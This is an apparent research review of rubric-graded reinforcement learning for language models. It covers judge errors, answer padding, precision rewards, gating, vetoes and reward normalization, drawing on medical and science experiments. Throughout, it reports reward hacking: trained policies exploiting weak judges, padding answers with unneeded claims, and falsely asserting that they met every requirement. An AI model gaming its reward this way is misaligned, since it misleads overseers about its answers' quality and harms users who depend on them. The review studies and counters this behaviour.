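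However, differences of two or three points are hard to interpret. The paper trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with each kind of dropout. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 26.2% and grouped dropout scored 25.1%. In the later pair, which produced the 2.8-point gain, ordinary dropout scored 23.1% and grouped dropout scored 25.9%. The two ordinary dropout runs therefore differ by about three points. The largest model's seven-point gain in science is well beyond that difference, but its two-point gain in medicine is within it.

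### How far to trust the stronger judges

A panel of models can also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts per domain. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and failures equal weight even when one is more common. These scores are in the range of agreement between human experts on similar tasks.

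In the comparison with experts, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel. There is little reason to assume the panel is right when the two disagree, so some of the 15–28% exploitation under the strong judge may be the panel's error. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so its disagreements with the panel are more likely to be its own mistakes. The comparison used answers from GPT-4 models, and the judges could be less reliable on answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

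Judges may also agree less as answers improve. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts about research reports from three AI systems. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.65 for the weakest system, 0.40 for the best, and 0.31 for the best system's core criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that exploitation rose under the weak judge in medicine at all three model sizes, so the rise is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. The flat trend under the strong judge comes from a single run per domain.

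### Checking a curve before reading it as learning

The first step is to save answers from several checkpoints and have a judge from another model family that never supplied the reward regrade them criterion by criterion. Each judge's pass rate on a criterion can then be plotted across checkpoints. The direction of the two curves matters more than the distance between them. Fixed error rates change a curve's height and steepness, but they can't make it fall while true satisfaction rises, provided the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. If the training judge's curve keeps rising and the other judge's doesn't, the further gains should not count as learning without other evidence.

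The judge that regrades the answers should give reasons and, where a criterion requires content, an exact quotation that a program can find in the answer. Judging one criterion at a time may also help. Pan and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2%, but Mahmoud and colleagues saw almost no difference. The gain Pan and colleagues found is probably exaggerated, because they had selected cases on which models disagreed when they read the whole rubric at once.

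Next, people should label a sample of answers for the criteria that matter most. With these labels, a developer can estimate $a$ and $f$ and solve the earlier formula for the true rate, a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\pi=\frac{p-f}{a-f}$$

The sample needs to include answers from late in training because $f$ can change. In the kidney example, the reported rate climbed to 61.5% while the true rate stayed at 5%. Correcting the reported rate with the original $f$ of 0.3 would give 52.5%. The new value of 0.6 gives the correct 5%, but measuring $f$ as 0.57 instead would give about 14%, so this check needs many labels when the judge is poor.

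If neither a panel nor human labels are available, the policy's own probabilities can provide a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of when that reward did. Under the weak judge, it stalled or reversed in mid-training, while the training reward showed no sign that training should stop. But the measure is a single number for the whole policy, so it can't identify which criterion's curve is wrong.

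## Do answers get better when more criteria are met?

Even a perfectly accurate judge checks only what the rubric lists. If a rubric lists ten facts to include and no faults to avoid, an answer gains points for each fact it includes, and padding and errors don't lower its score.

### Why rubrics list more to include than to avoid

Presence criteria carry about 90% of the weight in the training rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and about three quarters in HealthBench.

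A rubric writer can take what to include from a reference answer, but has to guess what will go wrong. The ibuprofen answer needs one kidney warning, but it could contain any number of wrong doses, invented studies or needless paragraphs about stretching. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide and the only criterion rewards saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid gets the same full score as one that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

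Gunjal and colleagues trained one model with machine-written pitfall criteria and another without them, and both scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The researchers suggest that a language model writing pitfalls in advance seldom predicts the mistakes a policy will make. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) supports this with an audit of answers that had exploited a rubric reward. The largest category, 33% of cases, was wrong or unsafe content that no criterion covered.

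### The same judges with and without the rubric

On 500 medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the one trained under the strong judge. The reference panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. The same panel judged both times, so the training judge's mistakes cannot explain the reversal.

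Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Medical prompts, before → after | Change | HealthBench, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | +1.07 | 4.60 → 5.44 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | −0.85 | 4.78 → 4.36 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | −2.91 | 5.42 → 4.04 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | −1.10 | 5.82 → 5.56 | −0.27 |
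| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | −0.15 | 5.11 → 5.14 | +0.03 |
| **Overall** | 4.91 → 3.89 | −1.02 | 4.64 → 4.41 | −0.24 |

(Some changes differ by 0.01 from the ratings beside them because of rounding.)

Completeness, which presence criteria measure most directly, was the only quality that clearly improved. The overall rating fell in all four main runs, but less with the stronger training judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

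The HealthBench decline is much smaller. The untrained model won 57% of the majority votes there, excluding ties, which is not far from an even split. Answers also grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the medical prompts.

A similar experiment had a much worse result. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same model on the same medical prompts with a different judge. When GPT-5.4 compared answers without a rubric, the trained model beat the untrained one in only 3.1% of comparisons on held-out medical prompts and 7.1% on HealthBench. Answers to the medical prompts had grown from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. In one example, the model answers a question about coughs and allergies, signs off, and then starts the answer again several times. In science, the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons, close to the 37.6%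 that Mahmoud and colleagues found under their strong judge.

### Longer answers and false claims

Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in answers to 200 medical prompts at eight checkpoints. As training went on, the answers contained more claims and more incorrect ones. To see whether these increases went together with meeting more criteria, they had to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. An invented example with two prompts shows how.

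| | Criteria met | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, early checkpoint | 60% | 1 |
| Easy prompt, late checkpoint | 70% | 2 |
| Hard prompt, early checkpoint | 20% | 4 |
| Hard prompt, late checkpoint | 30% | 5 |

On each prompt, the answer that meets more criteria also contains more incorrect claims. Yet across all four rows, the correlation between criteria met and incorrect claims is −0.84, because answers to the hard prompt meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. Subtracting each prompt's average from its figures removes this difference in difficulty, and the correlation becomes +1.

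With the same correction, the real data gave these correlations:

| Satisfaction of | Answer length | All claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence criteria | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence criteria contained more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was no higher. This is consistent with the model making more claims of roughly the same reliability.

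The correction does not address the fact that presence satisfaction, length and claim counts all rise during training. Any two quantities that rise together will correlate, even if neither affects the other. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence does not establish a cause.

Editing answers directly gives better evidence about what the reward encourages. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Adding relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points out of 100, and naming an item without discussing it raised it by 7.3. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, both smaller changes than the 1.1 points gained by paraphrasing. The reward therefore favored additions before any training. However, a strict judge should give little credit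 for material that no criterion required, so some of the 22.7 points may be the judge's error.

### Would other judges agree?

The result depends partly on the instructions given to the judges who had no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues told these judges to give 7 for factual correctness if they found no errors, 5 for one or two, and 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long with the same error rate will therefore score lower. They also told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

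Results from Ryu and colleagues show how much such wording can matter. Two of their experimental rewards produced models whose answers averaged about 6,700 characters. These models won only 20.7% and 14.3% of comparisons with the untrained model under the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, but 88.6% and 65.2% under instructions taken from Rezaei and colleagues. The second test left out the model trained with the ordinary reward, so it is unknown whether that model would still lose heavily under those instructions.

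Judges without a rubric do not always prefer the untrained model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared Qwen3-4B before and after rubric training in four domains. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
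| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The paper's explanation for the split in science is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro considered the added completeness worth the extra length and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

For medicine, the paper also reports scores on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which do not rely on a judge's general preference. Physicians wrote these criteria, and training did not use them. They test whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Training raised the ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but the consensus score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given a prompt that mentioned only a baby's fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion required that the referral not be buried in verbose text, so this measure also penalizes length,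 but for a clinical reason.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded these criteria, and it agreed with physicians almost as often as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1, an accuracy measure). A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a fall of only 8 points, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Some evidence also favors judging with a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues gave judge models pairs of answers, each with one answer that practitioners had approved and an altered version of it. Judge models of every size chose the approved answer more often when they had the rubric. But the test did not include answers that training had made several times longer, which is where judging with a rubric and judging without one conflict.

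Scores on outside benchmarks are also evidence against a general decline, although the gains are modest. After Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but its length-corrected win rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of general prompts, the win rate rose from 50.0% to 52.4%. A model trained on science and mathematics rubrics improved from 34.7% to 36.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, which amounts to about three more correct answers.

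In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training raised GPQA-Diamond scores by 3.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.9 for Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, Qwen3-4B lost 2.6 points and Qwen3-8B stayed level. These results are evidence against a broad loss of knowledge, but multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model pads its answers.

### Adding criteria against padding and errors

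If lopsided rubrics cause the problem, correcting the balance should help. Ryu and colleagues tested this in medicine by changing the reward while keeping the prompts, starting model and training judge the same.

| Reward | Weighted share of criteria met | Wins against untrained model | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
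| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier weights on absence criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria written at every step | 38.7% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference, no rubric score | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They hardly helped, and satisfaction of absence criteria ended at 34.0%, below the 37.2% under the ordinary rubric. This is probably because almost no long answer meets such strict requirements, so the two criteria seldom provide a learning signal.

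A less absolute criterion with more weight worked better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. About 46% of the untrained model's answers met it, so answers within a group would often have received different verdicts. Adding it raised the score on the physicians' consensus criteria from 26.0 to 34.2, which recovered less than a third of the loss, and did not lower the ordinary HealthBench score.

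The criterion also seems to depend more on length than on substance. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on it. Adding terms from the rubric to those answers raised the failure rate to 82%, while deleting their key sentence raised it only to 57%.

*AdvancedIF* (2025), the paper that introduced the instruction-following benchmark, describes two criteria aimed at specific tricks. The researchers added them after the model began, early in training, adding claims that its answers met every requirement. One criterion rules out artifacts such as verbose self-evaluation, and the other rules out answers that break off mid-sentence. Without these criteria, the model tended to produce such artifacts or overlong answers. The paper reports this tendency but gives no rates.

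### Penalizing length

Limiting answer length has had mixed results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length made medical answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The paper concludes that length did not cause the decline. But the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000, so the test does not show how answers as short as the untrained model's would score.

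A strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model shortened answers to 4,100 characters and raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 49.3. But the model learned little, since its ordinary HealthBench score was only 28.4, compared with 26.6 before training.

Penalties can also remove useful text. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), rubric training raised a model's score on CL-bench, a benchmark of learning from supplied context, from 22.8 to 24.6. With a penalty on long reasoning before the answer, the model scored 20.9, lower than before training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), however, removing a length penalty let responses grow without limit, with no matching gain in correctness.

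### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

The most successful reward in the table from Ryu and colleagues makes each added sentence justify itself. The judge splits an answer into $n$ units, roughly one sentence each, and decides whether each unit is necessary ($N_i=1$) and factually correct ($C_i=1$). Precision is the share of units that are both:

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i$$

The method identifies necessary sentences by dividing one point for each satisfied criterion equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences advise seeing a clinician, each receives a third of a point. A sentence is necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the judge chooses for that answer.

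The reward combines precision with the usual weighted share of criteria met, $R$:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A value of $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to coverage. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a ten-sentence answer meets 60% of the rubric, with five sentences both necessary and correct. Its reward is 0.55. Adding five more sentences, only one of them necessary and correct, raises coverage to 70% but lowers precision from 50% to 40%, so the reward falls to 0.51. The ordinary reward would have risen from 0.6 to 0.7.

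With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model's answers were less than half as long as under the ordinary reward, but the judge without a rubric rated them more complete (5.73 against 5.34). Factual correctness was 4.90 before training and fell to 3.77 under the ordinary reward, but only to 4.81 under the new one.

With $\beta$ at 1.25, satisfaction of presence criteria rose from 20.3% to 34.9%, almost as much as under the ordinary reward. Satisfaction of absence criteria rose from 40.4% to 42.9% instead of falling. This is the best evidence that the ordinary reward causes much of the padding, and that a model can meet more presence criteria without padding.

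The high win rate is less impressive than it looks because the evaluation instructions favor concise, accurate answers, which this reward also encourages. Training directly on a judge's overall preference produced nearly the same win rate, though the answers met fewer criteria. The method also uses the rubric to decide what is necessary, so it would count a useful warning as padding if the rubric's writer forgot to include it. In this experiment, the answers did not seem less safe after training, since the judge's safety rating rose from 5.46 to 6.06.

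## What do fixed scoring rules do to the balance?

Besides adding criteria to a rubric, developers can change the rule that turns its scores into a reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* distinguishes the rule's weights, which scale each criterion's contribution, from its aggregation method, which combines the scores. Developers usually fix both before training begins.

### Four answers under four rules

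Suppose the policy writes four new answers to the ibuprofen question, and only answer C gives the kidney warning.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a clinician | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Mentions blood pressure | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| States the kidney risk | 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| Makes no false dosing claim | 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |

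Two of the rules compared here are weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with the weights in the table. A third takes the minimum, so an answer scores only as well as its worst criterion. The fourth is a gate. It pays the weighted sum only if the answer meets every criterion in a chosen essential set $E$, and otherwise pays nothing:

$$R_i^{\min}=\min_j s_{ij}\qquad\qquad R_i^{\text{gate}}=\Big(\prod_{j\in E}s_{ij}\Big)\frac{\sum_j w_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

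Here the kidney warning is the only essential criterion. Each cell gives the reward, with the advantage in brackets.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 (+1.73) | 0.50 (−0.58) | 0.50 (−0.58) | 0.50 (−0.58) |
| Importance weights | 0.60 (+0.63) | 0.30 (−1.26) | 0.70 (+1.26) | 0.40 (−0.63) |
| Minimum | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Gate on the kidney warning | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.70 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |

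Equal weights reinforce A and make C less likely, even though C is the only answer that includes the kidney warning. Importance weights put C first, with 7 points out of 10 to A's 6, and the gate rewards only C. Scoring each answer by its lowest criterion gives all four zero, because each fails at least one, so the policy learns nothing.

How this affects each criterion depends on the average advantage of the answers that meet it minus the average advantage of those that don't. If the difference is positive, the update makes answers that meet the criterion more common.

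| Criterion | Equal weights | Importance weights | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a clinician | +0.77 | −1.69 | −2.31 |
| Mentions blood pressure | +1.15 | −0.63 | −1.15 |
| States the kidney risk | −0.77 | +1.69 | +2.31 |
| Makes no false dosing claim | +0.77 | +1.69 | +0.77 |

None of the rules improves all four criteria in this group. Rules that favor the kidney warning also discourage the clinician advice, because C, which has the warning, happens to lack the advice. This effect averages out over many groups if the criteria are unrelated, but not if answers with the warning regularly leave out the advice.

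### How often the strict rules teach nothing

The minimum and the gate can both leave a whole group without a learning signal. At the starting rates used earlier (90%, 50%, 5% and 70%), an answer meets all four criteria only 1.6% of the time if the verdicts are independent. About 88% of groups of eight would contain no perfect answer, and the minimum would score every answer in those groups zero. Longer rubrics make this worse. If a model meets each criterion 80% of the time, 40% of groups contain no perfect answer on a ten-criterion rubric, and 91% contain none on a twenty-criterion rubric. Graded scores reduce the problem, since an answer whose worst score is 3 out of 10 still ranks above one whose worst is 1.

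The gate fails less often, but for the same reason. If no response in a group includes a kidney warning, the gate gives no training signal, while a weighted sum would still give one for the other three criteria. At the start of training, when 5% of responses include the warning, this happens in about two in three groups.

Even when one answer in the group passes the gate, its advantage doesn't reflect how well it meets the other criteria. Dividing by the standard deviation gives C an advantage of +1.73 whether its weighted sum is 0.4 or 1.0. The other criteria affect the advantages of passing answers only when at least two answers pass. A gate therefore makes the policy learn the essential criterion before the rest, and learning stalls if too few answers meet the essential criterion.

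### Splitting a topic raises its weight

In a weighted sum, the number of criteria on a topic acts as a hidden weight. Suppose the rubric's writer replaces the blood-pressure criterion with three: that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, that it can weaken the effect of lisinopril, and that the patient should measure their blood pressure at home. If all the criteria have equal weight, the topic's share of the reward rises from a quarter to a half.

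Importance weights do not prevent this if the writer judges each criterion separately. Suppose each of the three new criteria keeps the old weight of 2, and A and B meet all three while C and D meet none. The scores out of 14 are then 10 for A, 7 for B, 7 for C and 4 for D. Answer C drops from first place to average, so its advantage is zero, even though the kidney warning's weight has not changed. Dividing the original weight of 2 among the three criteria would have kept C in first place.

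Rubrics also often repeat criteria outright. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tagged the criteria in a training set and found that 11.3% were duplicates, 7.2% concerned formatting, and 13.5% were critical. If all criteria had equal weight, the duplicates and formatting criteria together would count for more than the critical ones.

Some developers deliberately use the number of criteria to shape the reward. The rubric-writing prompt in *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for most criteria to concern what is visible in an image, and 59.3% of the resulting 352,938 criteria do. Others try to keep the count from distorting the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructs the model that writes the rubrics not to count a point twice or break it into too many pieces. A second step merges drafts from several models and removes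 duplicates.

### Four fixed rules on the same benchmarks

Huang and colleagues trained the same three models with four fixed scoring rules, keeping the prompts, rubrics and judge the same. One rule weighted the criteria equally, and another used weights that GPT-4o had assigned before training. A veto rule withheld the reward from any response that broke a "hard rule", a yes-or-no requirement such as a format or safety constraint. The last rule focused on the lowest-scoring criterion.

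The table gives averages over six benchmarks, four of them for models trained on general prompts and two for models trained on science prompts.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
| Minimum | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
| Equal weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
| GPT-4o's weights | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |

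Both weighted sums beat both strict rules on every model, by 2.7 to 5.1 points. Most of the difference comes from the general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B scored 71.81 with GPT-4o's weights and 56.83 with the minimum. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 57.49 there with the veto, below its untrained score of 63.36. On GPQA-Diamond and HealthBench, the strict rules trailed by at most 3.2 points.

This pattern fits the arithmetic above, because training provides less information about general quality when most of the rubric often has no effect on the score. However, Huang and colleagues do not report how often the strict rules left a group without a signal, or break down the results of these two rules by hard and easy criteria. Training with the strict rules may have improved the criteria they target and still led to lower benchmark scores.

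Choosing weights carefully made little difference here. GPT-4o's weights changed the average by between −0.2 and +0.9 points compared with equal weights. In *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on AI agent safety, using one set of weights for all tasks scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety across three models than letting the judge choose weights for each task. Usefulness differed by at most a point in either direction. By contrast, *Not All Criteria Matter* found a large benefit from importance weights on AlpacaEval. These studies used different rubrics and models, so the disagreement may come from how unequal the criteria were.

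One case from Huang and colleagues shows that a criterion with a large weight may still not improve. A user asks the model to pretend to be a man living in the UK. The rubric has one hard rule, that the answer must be in the first person, and five criteria on general quality. After training with fixed weights, the best-scoring answer was a third-person profile. It scored 2.0 out of 10 on the hard rule and between 7.8 and 9.0 on the other five criteria.

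Huang and colleagues conclude that general quality outweighed the hard rule, but more likely no answer in the final group was clearly in the first person, or the judge misread one that was. The rule had 37.5% of the weight, so the profile's total was only about 6 out of 10. A first-person answer with full marks on the rule would have beaten it by averaging 4.2 on the other criteria. If the group had no clearly first-person answer, no fixed weight could have helped.

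### Gates on essential criteria

The usual argument for a gate is that points earned on some criteria should not make up for points lost on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adds that a weighted sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist, ignoring how criteria depend on each other. For example, an answer could earn a point for listing the signs of kidney injury even after telling the patient that the three drugs are safe together.

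Yu and colleagues train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, with a gated reward. Each criterion is either essential or additional, has a weight from 1 to 3, and is scored from 0 to 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria score below 1. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

Before applying the gate, the method stretches the scores on each criterion to enlarge small differences within a group. If all answers in a group are above a pass threshold, it spreads their scores between 0.5 and 1. If none are, it keeps their scores between 0 and 0.5 so that failures cannot turn into passes. If some are on each side, the scores run from 0 to 1.

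This makes the gate depend partly on the other answers in the group. Suppose every answer copies two essential pieces of text from an image with at least 90% accuracy, and some copy both perfectly. Stretching lowers the scores of an answer at 90% on both to 0.5 each, which counts as two partial failures and makes its reward zero. The same answer would pass in a group where every other answer was equally accurate. Plain yes-or-no criteria do not have this problem, because stretching leaves their scores unchanged.

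The rubrics were short, averaging about three criteria in the data used to train the judge, which made the gate easier to pass. Yu and colleagues also made the gate more useful by keeping only prompts on which at least one of eight answers from the untrained model got no credit for an essential criterion. In their smallest dataset, this left 9,551 of 38,870 prompts. The filter still kept prompts on which every answer failed, where the gate gives no signal.

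Compared with training that rewarded only the final answer, the whole method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points on three training sets. The gain cannot be credited to the gate, because the paper reports no run without it and the method also changed the judge, the rubrics and the scaling of scores. The benchmarks mostly check final answers, so they do not show whether essential criteria improved at the expense of additional ones.

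### Vetoes on mistakes

In *V-Rubrics*, Tian and colleagues use a veto that works in the opposite direction. Their rubrics for image questions list criteria to satisfy, weighted from 1 to 5, and pitfalls to avoid. If the judge confirms a pitfall in an answer, the answer loses its credit for the final answer and for every other criterion.

In the ibuprofen example, a veto on false dosing claims would give B a reward of 0. The other three criteria have a total weight of 7, so A would score 3/7, C 4/7 and D 1/7. After GRPO's normalization, these rewards produce the same advantages as the importance weights did, because the veto takes 3 points from B and the dosing criterion was also worth 3 points in the weighted sum. The veto would be harsher than the weighted sum for an answer that had earned more than 3 points on the other criteria.

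A veto of this kind rarely leaves a group without a training signal, because most answers avoid the mistake. If 70% of answers make no false dosing claim, fewer than one in 10,000 groups of eight will consist entirely of answers that make one. The same all-or-nothing rule therefore removes much less training signal when it is applied to an absence criterion that the policy usually meets than to a presence criterion that it rarely meets.

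The veto is vulnerable to the judge's errors, since a single false alarm cancels all of an answer's credit. With three pitfalls and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, about 14% of faultless answers would lose all their credit. Tian and colleagues do not count a failed call to the judge as a violation, but this does not protect against wrong verdicts. Their judge also reads only the answer and the criterion, not the image. A policy could avoid pitfalls by making fewer claims, which would make its answers less complete. Tian and colleagues do not test the veto separately, so its effect on either kind of criterion is unknown.

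### When one reward dominates the other

Experiments with two or three separate rewards give clearer evidence about balance, because each reward has its own training curve. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct final answer and an equal one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, it rose almost to its maximum within about 100 steps, while the correctness reward dropped at first.

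Before training, the model exceeded the length limit in 91.5% of its answers on AIME, a mathematics competition. The limit was still easy to learn because the same change, writing less, works on every problem, much like adding a safety disclaimer.

Lowering the weight of the easy reward had little effect at first. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, Liu and colleagues reduced the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, but the share of overlong AIME answers moved by less than half a point under GRPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share. This is probably because all the answers in a group are often wrong on hard problems. The length reward is then the only reward that differs between them, and dividing by the standard deviation restores its full effect at any weight.

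### Normalizing each reward separately

Two papers propose nearly the same correction. Ichihara and colleagues, whose translation models had improved readability at the expense of accuracy, divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up. Liu and colleagues do this too, with optional weights, and then rescale the result over the whole training batch:

$$A_i\propto\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

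Ichihara and colleagues prove that with $K$ uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, every reward then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage. A reward no longer gains influence just because its scores vary more.

In English-to-Japanese translation, accuracy no longer fell below its starting level for any of the three models, but readability rose less than under ordinary GRPO.

| Model | Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Wins against untrained model |
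|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | Untrained | 0.66 | 0.70 | |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Normalized separately | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Normalized separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
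| Qwen2.5-3B | Normalized separately | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

The win rates come from GPT-4o-mini, which judged overall quality and was not used in training. For Qwen2.5-3B, both training scores barely changed while the win rate rose sharply, so the two scores evidently missed much of what affected the win rate.

Training can also neglect the easier reward. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO raised correct formatting from 4.7% to 76.3% and accuracy from 17.9% to 30.2%. Normalizing the two rewards separately raised them further, to 80.7% and 32.8%. With GRPO that did not divide by the standard deviation, accuracy still reached 29.3%, but correct formatting fell to 0%, probably because the correctness reward's wider range let it outweigh the format reward.

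Normalizing each rubric criterion separately strengthens the signal from rare successes, but it also strengthens the signal from rare failures, which limits how much it helps the kidney warning. In the four-answer example with equal weights, C gains 1.73 for being the only answer with the warning and loses 1.73 for being the only one without the clinician advice. Its total is −0.42, equal to D's and higher than B's, but still negative. Separate normalization also doesn't correct for a topic split into several criteria, because correlated criteria keep their extra influence.

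*V-Rubrics* tested this on full rubrics. Rewarding only final answers produced an average of 66.25 across four general and academic benchmark scores. Adding an ordinary weighted rubric sum raised the average to 67.74, and normalizing each criterion separately raised it to 68.04. The last version also limited each criterion's credit to the text up to the sentence that satisfied it, so the extra 0.3 points reflect two changes. A difference that small could also easily be noise.

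### Making the easy reward conditional

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the length reward only when the final answer was correct. A short wrong answer then gets no reward, so the policy cannot gain the easier length reward before it learns to answer correctly. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The last column shows its average accuracy on AIME and four other mathematics benchmarks.

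| Training | Overlong AIME answers | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.6% | 55.4% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | 2.1% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Normalized separately | 0.2% | 53.1% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 29.2% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| Normalized separately, conditional length reward | 12.3% | 57.7% | 70.3% |

Under GRPO, the condition recovered about three points on AIME but left the average unchanged and made many more answers too long. Combining it with separate normalization gave the best accuracy while keeping most answers within the limit. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points there are uncertain. The condition also made the weights work more predictably, as lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

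This is milder than a gate, because it withholds only the easy reward and an answer can still earn the hard one on its own. In the ibuprofen rubric, a developer could always give points for avoiding false doses, but give points for the clinician advice and the blood-pressure remark only in answers that include the kidney warning. Answers A to D would then score 3, 0, 7 and 3 points. C still comes first, and A and D still beat B. If no answer in a group gave the warning, the policy could still learn to avoid false doses, which it couldn't do under the full gate. But it would learn nothing about the two withheld criteria until an answer gave the warning.

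## Can weights that change during training restore the balance?

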